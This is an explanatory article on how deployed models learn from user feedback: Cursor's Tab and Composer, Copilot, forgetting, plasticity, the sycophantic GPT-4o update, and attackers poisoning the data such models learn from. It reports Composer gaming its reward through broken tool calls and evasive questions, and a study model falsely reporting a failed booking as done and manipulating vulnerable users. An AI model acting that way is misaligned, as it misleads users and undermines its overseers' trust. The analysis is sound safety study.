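Take a toy policy with one parameter. In one recurring situation, the model shows its suggestion with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% at $\theta = 0$. The slope of $\log \pi$ is then +0.5 for showing the suggestion and −0.5 for showing nothing. Over 1,000 requests the model shows the suggestion 500 times, and users accept it 200 times and reject it 300 times. The estimated gradient is

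$$\frac{200(0.75)(0.5) + 300(-0.25)(0.5) + 500(0)(-0.5)}{1000} = 0.0375$$

With a step size of 4, $\theta$ rises to 0.15 and the model shows the suggestion 53.7% of the time. If users had accepted only 10% of the suggestions, the gradient would have been −0.0375 and the rate would have dropped to 46.3%. The method can therefore follow drift without anyone labelling data. When a new version of a programming library makes a familiar completion wrong, users accept it less often, and the next updates lower $\theta$ so that the model shows it less often.

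The gradient estimate is noisy because each request contributes 0.375, −0.125 or 0, while the average is 0.0375. With 20 requests, the standard error is about 0.04, roughly as large as the gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes about 2,200 requests. A real network also has to learn about a vast number of situations at once. Jackson and colleagues report that training Composer on live feedback is noisy and needs large batches.

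### Why the data must be fresh

The formula averages over actions that the current policy takes. Each update changes the policy, so the stored reactions are to actions the old policy took. Suppose Tab used to suggest an outdated function, users rejected it, and the model has stopped suggesting it. Last week's log still contains those rejections, so training on it again would push the model even further from that function, and perhaps from useful ones like it. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to keep their data on-policy or nearly so.

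Getting on-policy data for Tab requires releasing the updated model and waiting for people to use it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive during one cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

An operator can reuse older data by reweighting it, as with the labels that active learning selects. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), production systems record the probability of each logged action and correct for it during learning. If the old policy showed a suggestion 50% of the time and the new one would show it 80% of the time, each time it was shown counts $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ times and each time it was not shown counts $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ times. The weights again add noise. If the old policy had shown the suggestion only 2% of the time, each time it was shown would count 40 times.

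Weights also cannot recover users' reactions to suggestions that the old policy never showed. Marking an email "spam" rules out "not spam", but rejecting a line of code doesn't show which other line, if any, the programmer would have accepted. Accepting a line doesn't show whether users would accept another more often. Suppose users accept suggestion A 30% of the time and would accept B 60% of the time. A model that always shows A earns an average reward of +0.05 and collects no data showing that B would earn +0.35.

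The policy therefore has to explore by sometimes trying actions that it currently rates lower. Language models already do this to some extent because they draw their tokens at random. Exploration gives some users worse suggestions than the model could have given them, but too little exploration slows adaptation, so a model that has nearly stopped doing something is slow to learn that people want it again. In the toy example, even if 40% of users would accept the suggestion, the expected gradient is 25 times smaller when the model shows it 1% of the time than when it shows it 50% of the time.

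The formula also treats the mix of states, $P(s)$, as fixed. But an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code that the model is given next, so Tab changes its own inputs. As in the bank loan example, each round of on-policy data reflects the new mix, but the gradient doesn't account for the next change in it.

### Stored votes and occasional releases

Chatbot developers more often store feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and train on it in occasional batches. They typically train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used votes from ChatGPT users as one reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

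Stored votes come only from people who choose to vote, and they rate replies from an earlier version of the model. During training, the reward model's scores replace users' judgments, so if it overrates a new kind of reply, users can't object until after the release. But working in batches gives the developer time to inspect the votes, remove suspicious ones and test a single candidate for weeks, whereas Cursor has a few hours.

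A model can learn from users without being updated continuously. GitHub trains Copilot's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit with reinforcement learning, but updates it through separate releases. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that since 24 April 2026, GitHub's training data can include prompts, outputs, code snippets and feedback from individual subscribers who have not opted out. Members of the public can therefore influence later models, even if GitHub releases them rarely.

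### Cursor's two systems

Jain reports that the Tab model trained this way, which became the default in September 2025, makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), and the benefit was that they rejected fewer. The size of that drop depends on the old accept rate, which Cursor does not give. For every 100 suggestions the old model made, rejections would have dropped from 75 to about 54 if the old rate was 25%, and from 50 to about 28 if it was 50%.

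Cursor reported these figures itself, without giving a sample size, a duration or a description of how it compared the two models. The figures also don't show how much the live loop contributed. GitHub reached a very similar trade-off with a model it updates only occasionally. Its November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the version it replaced and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service, but it relies on Cursor's account and adds no independent evidence.

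Another reasonable aim is to increase the amount of code users accept, rather than the share of suggestions they accept. Cognition, which owns the rival editor Windsurf, reports in *Windsurf Tab v2* that its new completion model gets 25–75% more code accepted. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company used reinforcement learning to make each suggestion longer while keeping the acceptance rate steady, in order to save as many keystrokes as possible. Users can also choose how bold the suggestions should be.

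Composer, Cursor's second system, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over several steps. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and live training replaces the simulated person with real users. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. After the update, the engineers run the new model on tests including Cursor's own CursorBench, and release it if it shows no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

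In March 2026, Cursor published the results of an A/B test, which serves two versions to different users over the same period, for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits persist in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no absolute rates, sample size, margin of error or duration, but chance is probably the lesser concern. If 80% of edits persisted before and the increase is relative, the new figure is 81.8%. About 4,000 independent edits in each group would make that difference two standard errors, and Cursor presumably had far more. The larger concern is that Composer's reward depends partly on its edits, so the test may have measured something close to what the training was already maximising. An agent can also make its edits last longer by avoiding risky ones, and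 Composer did at one point learn to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) gives a much fuller account of its test. Its model, trained with reinforcement learning, adds queries to a player's search. The researchers ran it on live traffic for a week without showing users the results, then randomly assigned 10% of traffic to the new system and 10% to the old one for four days. The number of games that each user found through search and played for more than a minimum time rose by only 0.34% ($p < 0.001$).

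It is also unclear how much of Composer's later progress came from online reinforcement learning. Cursor attributed the improvements in Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more advanced training environments and new learning methods (Chowdhry, 2026, *Cursor*).

### A weekly loop in video search

*CoRe* (2026) describes a later production system outside coding, in which a model rewrites users' queries for a large video-search service. Each week the system trains a candidate model, compares it with the deployed one on data held out from that week, and deploys it automatically if it passes. The weekly gains in reward were small but mostly positive, and the stability measures hardly changed.

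Here the reward comes from another network, which scores how relevant the videos are to the query, rather than directly from what users do. The reward therefore depends less on individual users' moods, but it can change when that network changes. The service upgraded its relevance model in early March, so the same rewrite could receive a different reward from one week to the next even if what users wanted had not changed.

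### Learning more than one number from a reaction

A single reward does not show a model how to improve. Three research systems from 2026 are designed to extract more information from each interaction: *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues), *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues).

| System | Signal | How it changes the parameters | Source of the feedback |
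|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | The code that the user finally keeps | Supervised fine-tuning | Users of Tencent's CodeBuddy |
| OpenClaw-RL | The next message or tool result | Rewards plus hints | Simulated users and software environments |
| Online Experiential Learning | Descriptions of what happened | Distillation of written notes | Two text games |

Echo is the closest of the three to Tab, but it does not use reinforcement learning. When CodeBuddy receives a request for a completion, it records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, then treats the code now between the two recorded parts as the right answer. A larger language model trims this code to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request. Another check removes faulty code, passwords and malicious patterns. The completion model then trains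 on the result as it would on an ordinary labelled example.

This avoids the problem of outputs that nobody saw, because the programmer writes the better answer. The model still has to learn when to suggest nothing, so the training set includes some empty examples. With 50,000 examples, one empty example to every ten others worked best, and a higher share made the model offer suggestions too rarely.

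Over five months, CodeBuddy's acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users it was 25.01% with the ordinary fine-tuned model and 37.55% with the Echo model. The share of new code written by AI rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3% at Tencent Cloud. The five-month rise is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the team kept changing its training pipeline and users may have changed too. Hande Dong and colleagues call these production measures "un-gamifiable", which is too strong. A model can raise its acceptance rate just by making no suggestion in difficult cases, as the arithmetic for Tab shows. They do recognise another weakness, that programmers may keep code that is a quick hack.

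OpenClaw-RL trains personal agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. When the user replies, a judge model votes several times on whether the agent's previous action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neutral (0), and the majority becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates the probability of each token. In its simplest form, which an early project page for *OpenClaw-RL* gives, the signal for token $a$ is

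$$A = \log \pi(a\mid s+\text{hint}) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

If the hint raises a token's probability from 10% to 40%, $A$ is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and training makes that token more likely even without the hint. If the probability falls from 30% to 3%, $A$ is −2.30. For personal agents, Wang and colleagues limit $A$ to between −1 and 1 because extreme values made training unstable. The system uses both rewards and hints because almost every reply yields a reward but only some yield a hint.

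The evidence is inconsistent on whether hints or rewards matter more. On the project page, training with hints alone scored 0.72 after 16 updates, while training with rewards alone scored 0.23. In the later paper, training with rewards alone took about half as many sessions to satisfy users as training with hints alone. The tasks and measures differed, but combining hints and rewards worked best in both cases.

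Online Experiential Learning dispenses with rewards altogether. The model plays a game whose rules it has to discover, and the game describes the outcome of each move in words. The model then writes notes on what it has learned. For training, one copy of the model, the teacher, sees the notes $e$ and the game so far $x$, while the student sees only $x$ and writes a response $y$. Training reduces the difference between their predictions for each token of that response:

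$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid e,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Because the teacher can score any response, the student can train on fresh responses of its own without a new release each time. The responses are therefore on-policy, although the game positions come from earlier play. When the student trained on the teacher's responses instead, it did worse at the game and got worse at following unrelated instructions.

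In a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned more from its own experience than from a stronger model's. It succeeded 7.3% of the time at first, 22.7% after learning from the larger model's notes, and 31.1% after learning from its own. But the lake was a three-by-three grid and no people took part, so the result is weak evidence about learning from real users, whose comments may be mistaken or contradictory.

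### Changing the parameters or keeping notes

An agent can also adapt without changing its parameters, by saving notes about earlier conversations and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. Wang and colleagues compared their system with two such methods, Mem0 and Cognee. Language models played a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent met a user's preferences in its first reply three times in a row.

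| Method | Optimised for all three together | Optimised for each separately |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Updating the parameters was faster only when the three users shared a model. With separate optimisation, the averages were practically equal, and for the student, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions while updating the parameters needed 19.2. The test also favoured simple habits, such as the student objecting to bold text and numbered lists, and the assistant rejecting anything under 100 tokens. The figures are averages of only five runs.

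Online Experiential Learning makes a more direct comparison by putting the same notes first in a model's prompt and then in its parameters. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of puzzles without notes, 18.2% with notes in its prompt and 21.4% after training on them. Adding more notes to the prompt eventually stopped helping, which Qingxiu Dong and colleagues attribute to the prompt's limited space.

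That limit may matter less for larger models. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the view that updating parameters from deployment may be unnecessary. A model might instead keep six months of experience, as much as a new employee might need to become productive, in its context window (the text it can read at once). Experiments with small models playing games with at most 8,192 tokens of notes cannot show whether that would work. Wang and colleagues object that stored notes, unlike parameter updates, make every later request longer. Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes MetaClaw, which joins a language model to a growing library of skills.

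An operator can read a bad stored note, delete it and usually keep it from affecting other users. A bad update to shared parameters affects everyone who uses that model, and undoing it generally means restoring an earlier version or training again. However, testing can miss a change in behaviour caused by notes. If a tester replays old prompts without them, the model may answer exactly as before while its users get quite different answers.

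## How can updating make a model worse without any attacker?

An update can make a model worse even if every user is honest and every label is correct. Training on new cases can damage what the network learned from old ones, or make it less able to learn. When the training signal comes from users' reactions, the reward may not reflect a fault in the model's replies, or users may reward replies that are bad for them.

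### How new training overwrites old skills

A network keeps everything it has learned in the same parameters, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil another. Researchers call a severe loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. A spam filter with only two parameters is enough to show it. The filter gives each email the score

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the email contains a link and $x_2$ is 1 if it mentions a prize. A positive score means spam. With both parameters at 0.5, a prize email with a link scores 1, which is correct, but a genuine newsletter with a link and no prize scores 0.5, which is a false alarm. The operator fine-tunes the filter on newsletters alone, with a target score of −1. Only $w_1$ affects their score, so training moves $w_1$ to −1 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5. The prize email now scores −0.5 and reaches the inbox.

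Parameters of −1 and 2 would have handled both kinds of email, but nothing in the newsletters pushes $w_2$ upwards. Replaying some old prize emails would solve this. Another remedy, which needs no old data, is a penalty for moving away from the old parameters. If training minimises

$$(w_1 + 1)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1 - 0.5)^2$$

with $\lambda = 1$, then $w_1$ ends at −0.25. The newsletter scores −0.25 and the prize email 0.25, so the filter gets both right, though only just. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5 the filter forgets the prize email, and if it is above 2 the filter goes on flagging newsletters.

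*MSSR* (2026) points out that in a large model, a penalty on parameters requires a reliable estimate of which of billions of weights matter. Replay only changes the data, but the operator may no longer have the old data, or may never have had it. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a way around this. Jupiter-N's developers fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included some of its original training data and answers that the unmodified model had written to ordinary chat prompts. Anyone who can run the old model can generate such answers.

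Updating can also make a model lose safe behaviour. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can remove a language model's safety guardrails.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model to do maths, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested each on older skills, such as general knowledge and programming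 for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

The models learned the new tasks through reinforcement learning with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning gave similar results on the new tasks but made the models much worse at the old ones, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in somewhat larger models. The table shows the gain in accuracy on the training task and the average loss on other tasks, which included maths and two safety tests. A negative loss is a small improvement.

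| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
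| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the old model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones in proportion to how often they appear, so it tends towards 75% and 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on a textbook that always gives the second answer tends towards 0% and 100%. Both methods end with a model that is always correct, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.22 for reinforcement learning and 1.61 for fine-tuning. In a simplified setting, they prove that policy gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the old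 one.

The researchers tested the idea on a small network trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%. When the researchers chose training labels that minimized this divergence, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends on the answers a model trains on rather than on the training algorithm.

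The divergence is a much less reliable guide in language models. It accounted for 71% of the variation in Shenfeld's own language-model experiments. Howard Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each comparison included only six models.

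The evidence for training on a model's own recent answers is better. Howard Chen and colleagues trained models using GRPO without its usual KL divergence penalty, and in most cases the models still forgot very little. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written. The model forgot a great deal when it wrote all the answers before training began, but little or nothing when it wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. An operator can therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning. Style may be part of the reason. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that fitting the style of somebody else's answers can disturb earlier predictions even when all those answers are correct.

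However, a model can forget less than it would under supervised fine-tuning and still forget a lot. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had used tasks too familiar to the models. They took a model that reads images and text and trained it on five newer tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. The table compares the model's average accuracy on the tasks, measured just after it learned each one, with its average accuracy after it had learned all five.

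| Method | Just after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a related method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO without the penalty lost 11 points, about half as much as supervised fine-tuning. This fits a simulation by Howard Chen and colleagues in which a model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget once the new task was far enough from what it already did. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on image tasks, but the models still forgot a significant amount.

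Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty checks the wrong prompts. It compares the old and new models on the new task, while forgetting happens on the old ones:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})}_{\text{the usual penalty}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}_{\text{what limits forgetting}}$$

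They prove that a small value of the second quantity guarantees a small loss of reward on the old task. The first quantity is a good substitute only when the two tasks are similar. In their table, the usual penalty does better than their argument suggests, cutting GRPO's loss from 11 points to 6.5, but they report no consistent benefit across three model sizes. Their method marks the parameters that moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters barely helped. The results are impressive, but the same team designed both the method and the benchmark.

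It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from reinforcement learning itself. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot models, but concluded that this also depended on using a large pretrained model and LoRA, the small add-on to the weights described earlier. A model that forgets less may also adapt more slowly, which would be a problem for an operator trying to keep up with drift. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports this trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions.

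The main language-model comparisons used rewards that a computer could check, such as whether a sum was right. They are evidence about the training method, but they don't show that a model will keep its skills when the reward is a user's click.

### When a network stops learning

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. The standard demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained an image classifier on thousands of small tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish a new pair of classes, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers tested the network only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks could not affect the score. On early tasks, the network got up to 88% of the test images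 right. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

In another experiment, they taught a network to recognise 100 classes of image, adding five at a time and continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first this network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Replay therefore does not prevent loss of plasticity, since this network was replaying all the earlier classes.

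The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

Most of the units in the robot's network had gone dormant, meaning they almost never became active. A unit that outputs zero for every input usually receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. The weights had also grown steadily, and penalising large weights helped in many cases. Dohare and colleagues got the best results with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values.

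For a malware detector, a warm start may therefore be better than a cold start for the first few updates and worse after many, so results from a few years of monthly updates may not last. Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources to test large language models, and 2,000 updates to Composer may not resemble 2,000 unrelated image tasks. An operator can check for the problem by occasionally training a fresh network on the same data and comparing it with the updated one.

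### Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Reinforcement learning can also make the model worse while working as designed, if the reward measures the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues describe two such cases of reward hacking in Cursor's Composer.

Cursor's Composer model reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

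Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average. In the policy gradient formula, discarding a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so a broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Training can make broken calls more likely without ever rewarding them, because it makes valid attempts less likely and all the probabilities must add up to 1. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, it is never better than a valid attempt.

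The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor couldn't simply penalize questions, since it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. A quirk in the reward meant that asking always remained the safer choice, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

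Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but also more likely to be exposed, because real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate it. They make this conditional on "If our reward truly captures what users want", which brings the argument close to circular, because such a reward would leave nothing to hack. In the first case, complaints about broken calls would have had no effect, because Cursor was discarding those examples. In the second, Cursor says that monitoring caught the problem. Any single question may have looked reasonable to the programmer who received it.

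Real users make a reward hack harder to sustain when they can see the fault and the reward records their reaction, but either condition can fail. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the model was supposed to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the tool call, and they tended to give a bad vote if they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

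A real traveller would find out at the airport, long after voting. Feedback on code can also come too early. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a month later probably doesn't count against it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users sometimes reward bad behaviour even when they can see it clearly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

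The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the votes had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, but it did not blame the votes alone.

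An extra reward signal, such as votes, can make a model worse by changing which replies it favors. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on votes, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches when votes make up one third, a threshold the developer cannot determine from the votes.

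The results of OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and released the model. Like Composer's A/B test, this one was weak evidence, because its measures included votes, which the training had just maximised.

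By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who come to regret flattery, but not with those who go on enjoying it.

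This account comes entirely from OpenAI. It did not publish the weight it gave each reward signal or an experiment that removed the signals one at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem came from votes.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A model can also learn to behave badly only towards people who will reward it for doing so. In another of their settings, Williams and colleagues had simulated users tell a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as to take drugs again. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, upvoted replies that encouraged the desire, while the others preferred sound advice. The users' background descriptions contained clues to which group they belonged to, such as signs that someone was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

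Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. The average approval rate would hide this or make it look like progress. If those 2% went from approving half of the model's replies to approving all of them, overall approval would rise by one percentage point.

The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though in some settings the trained model then learned subtler kinds of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

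These were simulations with a small model from 2024, and the hints about which users were gameable were probably easier to find than in real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training on votes can produce this behaviour, but they give little indication of how often it does so in commercial chatbots. The GPT-4o update shows that a developer can release a model that pleases people too much, but not that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable users.

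### What replay, penalties and mixed rewards can fix

Replay protects the skills that its examples cover, but it doesn't fix a faulty reward, which still reinforces the same bad behaviour on live prompts. The safety training that Williams and colleagues mixed in is similar to replay. With it, the model did well on prompts like those in the safety data but kept manipulating users on other prompts.

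Mixing rewards can correct a signal that favours the wrong replies if another signal measures what the first one misses and has enough weight. OpenAI's main reward seems to have provided this correction until the April update. No mixture of rewards would have fixed Composer's broken tool calls, because the examples containing them never reached the training step.

A penalty for moving away from the old model limits the damage from a faulty reward, as well as some forgetting. If the reward for reply $y$ is $r$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy is

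$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the old model flattered users 5% of the time, and the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher than the candid one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the new model flatters users 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, it does so 74% of the time, and without a penalty the rate would approach 100%. The penalty slows good changes just as much, because it doesn't depend on whether a change is good.

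The choice of old model in the penalty also matters. If the penalty measures each update's distance from the version just before it, every step can be small while the total change keeps growing. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a new reference each time, the share of flattering replies rises from 5% to 10%, 21%, 37%, 56% and then 74%, so five updates produce the same share as one update with a weaker penalty. Measuring from a fixed older version prevents this, but it also limits how much the model can adapt to drift, which was the purpose of the updates.

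## How can an attacker poison a model through the data and labels it keeps learning from?

An attacker who wants a deployed model to fail can supply some of the data it learns from. The harm this does depends on what the attacker can see, what they control and what they want. Security researchers call a description of these three things a threat model.

An attacker may know the model's parameters and see every batch of training data, or may know only that the operator retrains now and then. A spammer's knowledge is somewhere in between, because anyone can open an account with an email service and send test messages to that account. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. Kloft and Laskov reason that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret, and that someone who can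 watch the same network traffic can build much the same model.

Attackers usually know more about a learning system than they can control. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) observes that they can rarely access a stored training database directly but can often add data to it, for example through the websites and decoy computers that collect malware samples. An attacker may control only the inputs, as when a spammer sends messages that other people mark as spam, or only the labels, as when an account clicks "not spam" on other people's messages.

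The attacker may want the model to fail in general, or to make one particular mistake, such as blocking a rival's email. A third aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. General failure is the easiest to notice because accuracy falls, while the other two can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

### Why repeated updates help an attacker

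When an operator updates a model repeatedly, an attacker can supply a little poison, wait for the next version, send a test message to see what has changed, and adjust. If the operator trained the model only once, the attacker would have to prepare all the poison in advance. The attacker can also change the model slowly, because if the operator compares each version only with the one before, a series of small changes can pass every check, as with the flattering replies in the last section.

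Repeated updates also make a poisoning attack harder to sustain. New clean data dilute the old poisoned examples or push them out of the training set, so the attacker has to keep supplying more, and each batch gives the operator another chance to detect the attack.

### Two attacks on spam filters

SpamBayes was a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in good mail. If $s_w$ is the share of spam training emails that contain word $w$, and $h_w$ is the share of good ones, the raw score is

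$$\frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

The filter smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones, up to 150 per message, into a verdict of spam, good or unsure.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested an attack that needs no false labels. The attacker sends emails filled with ordinary words, the recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are a sign of spam.

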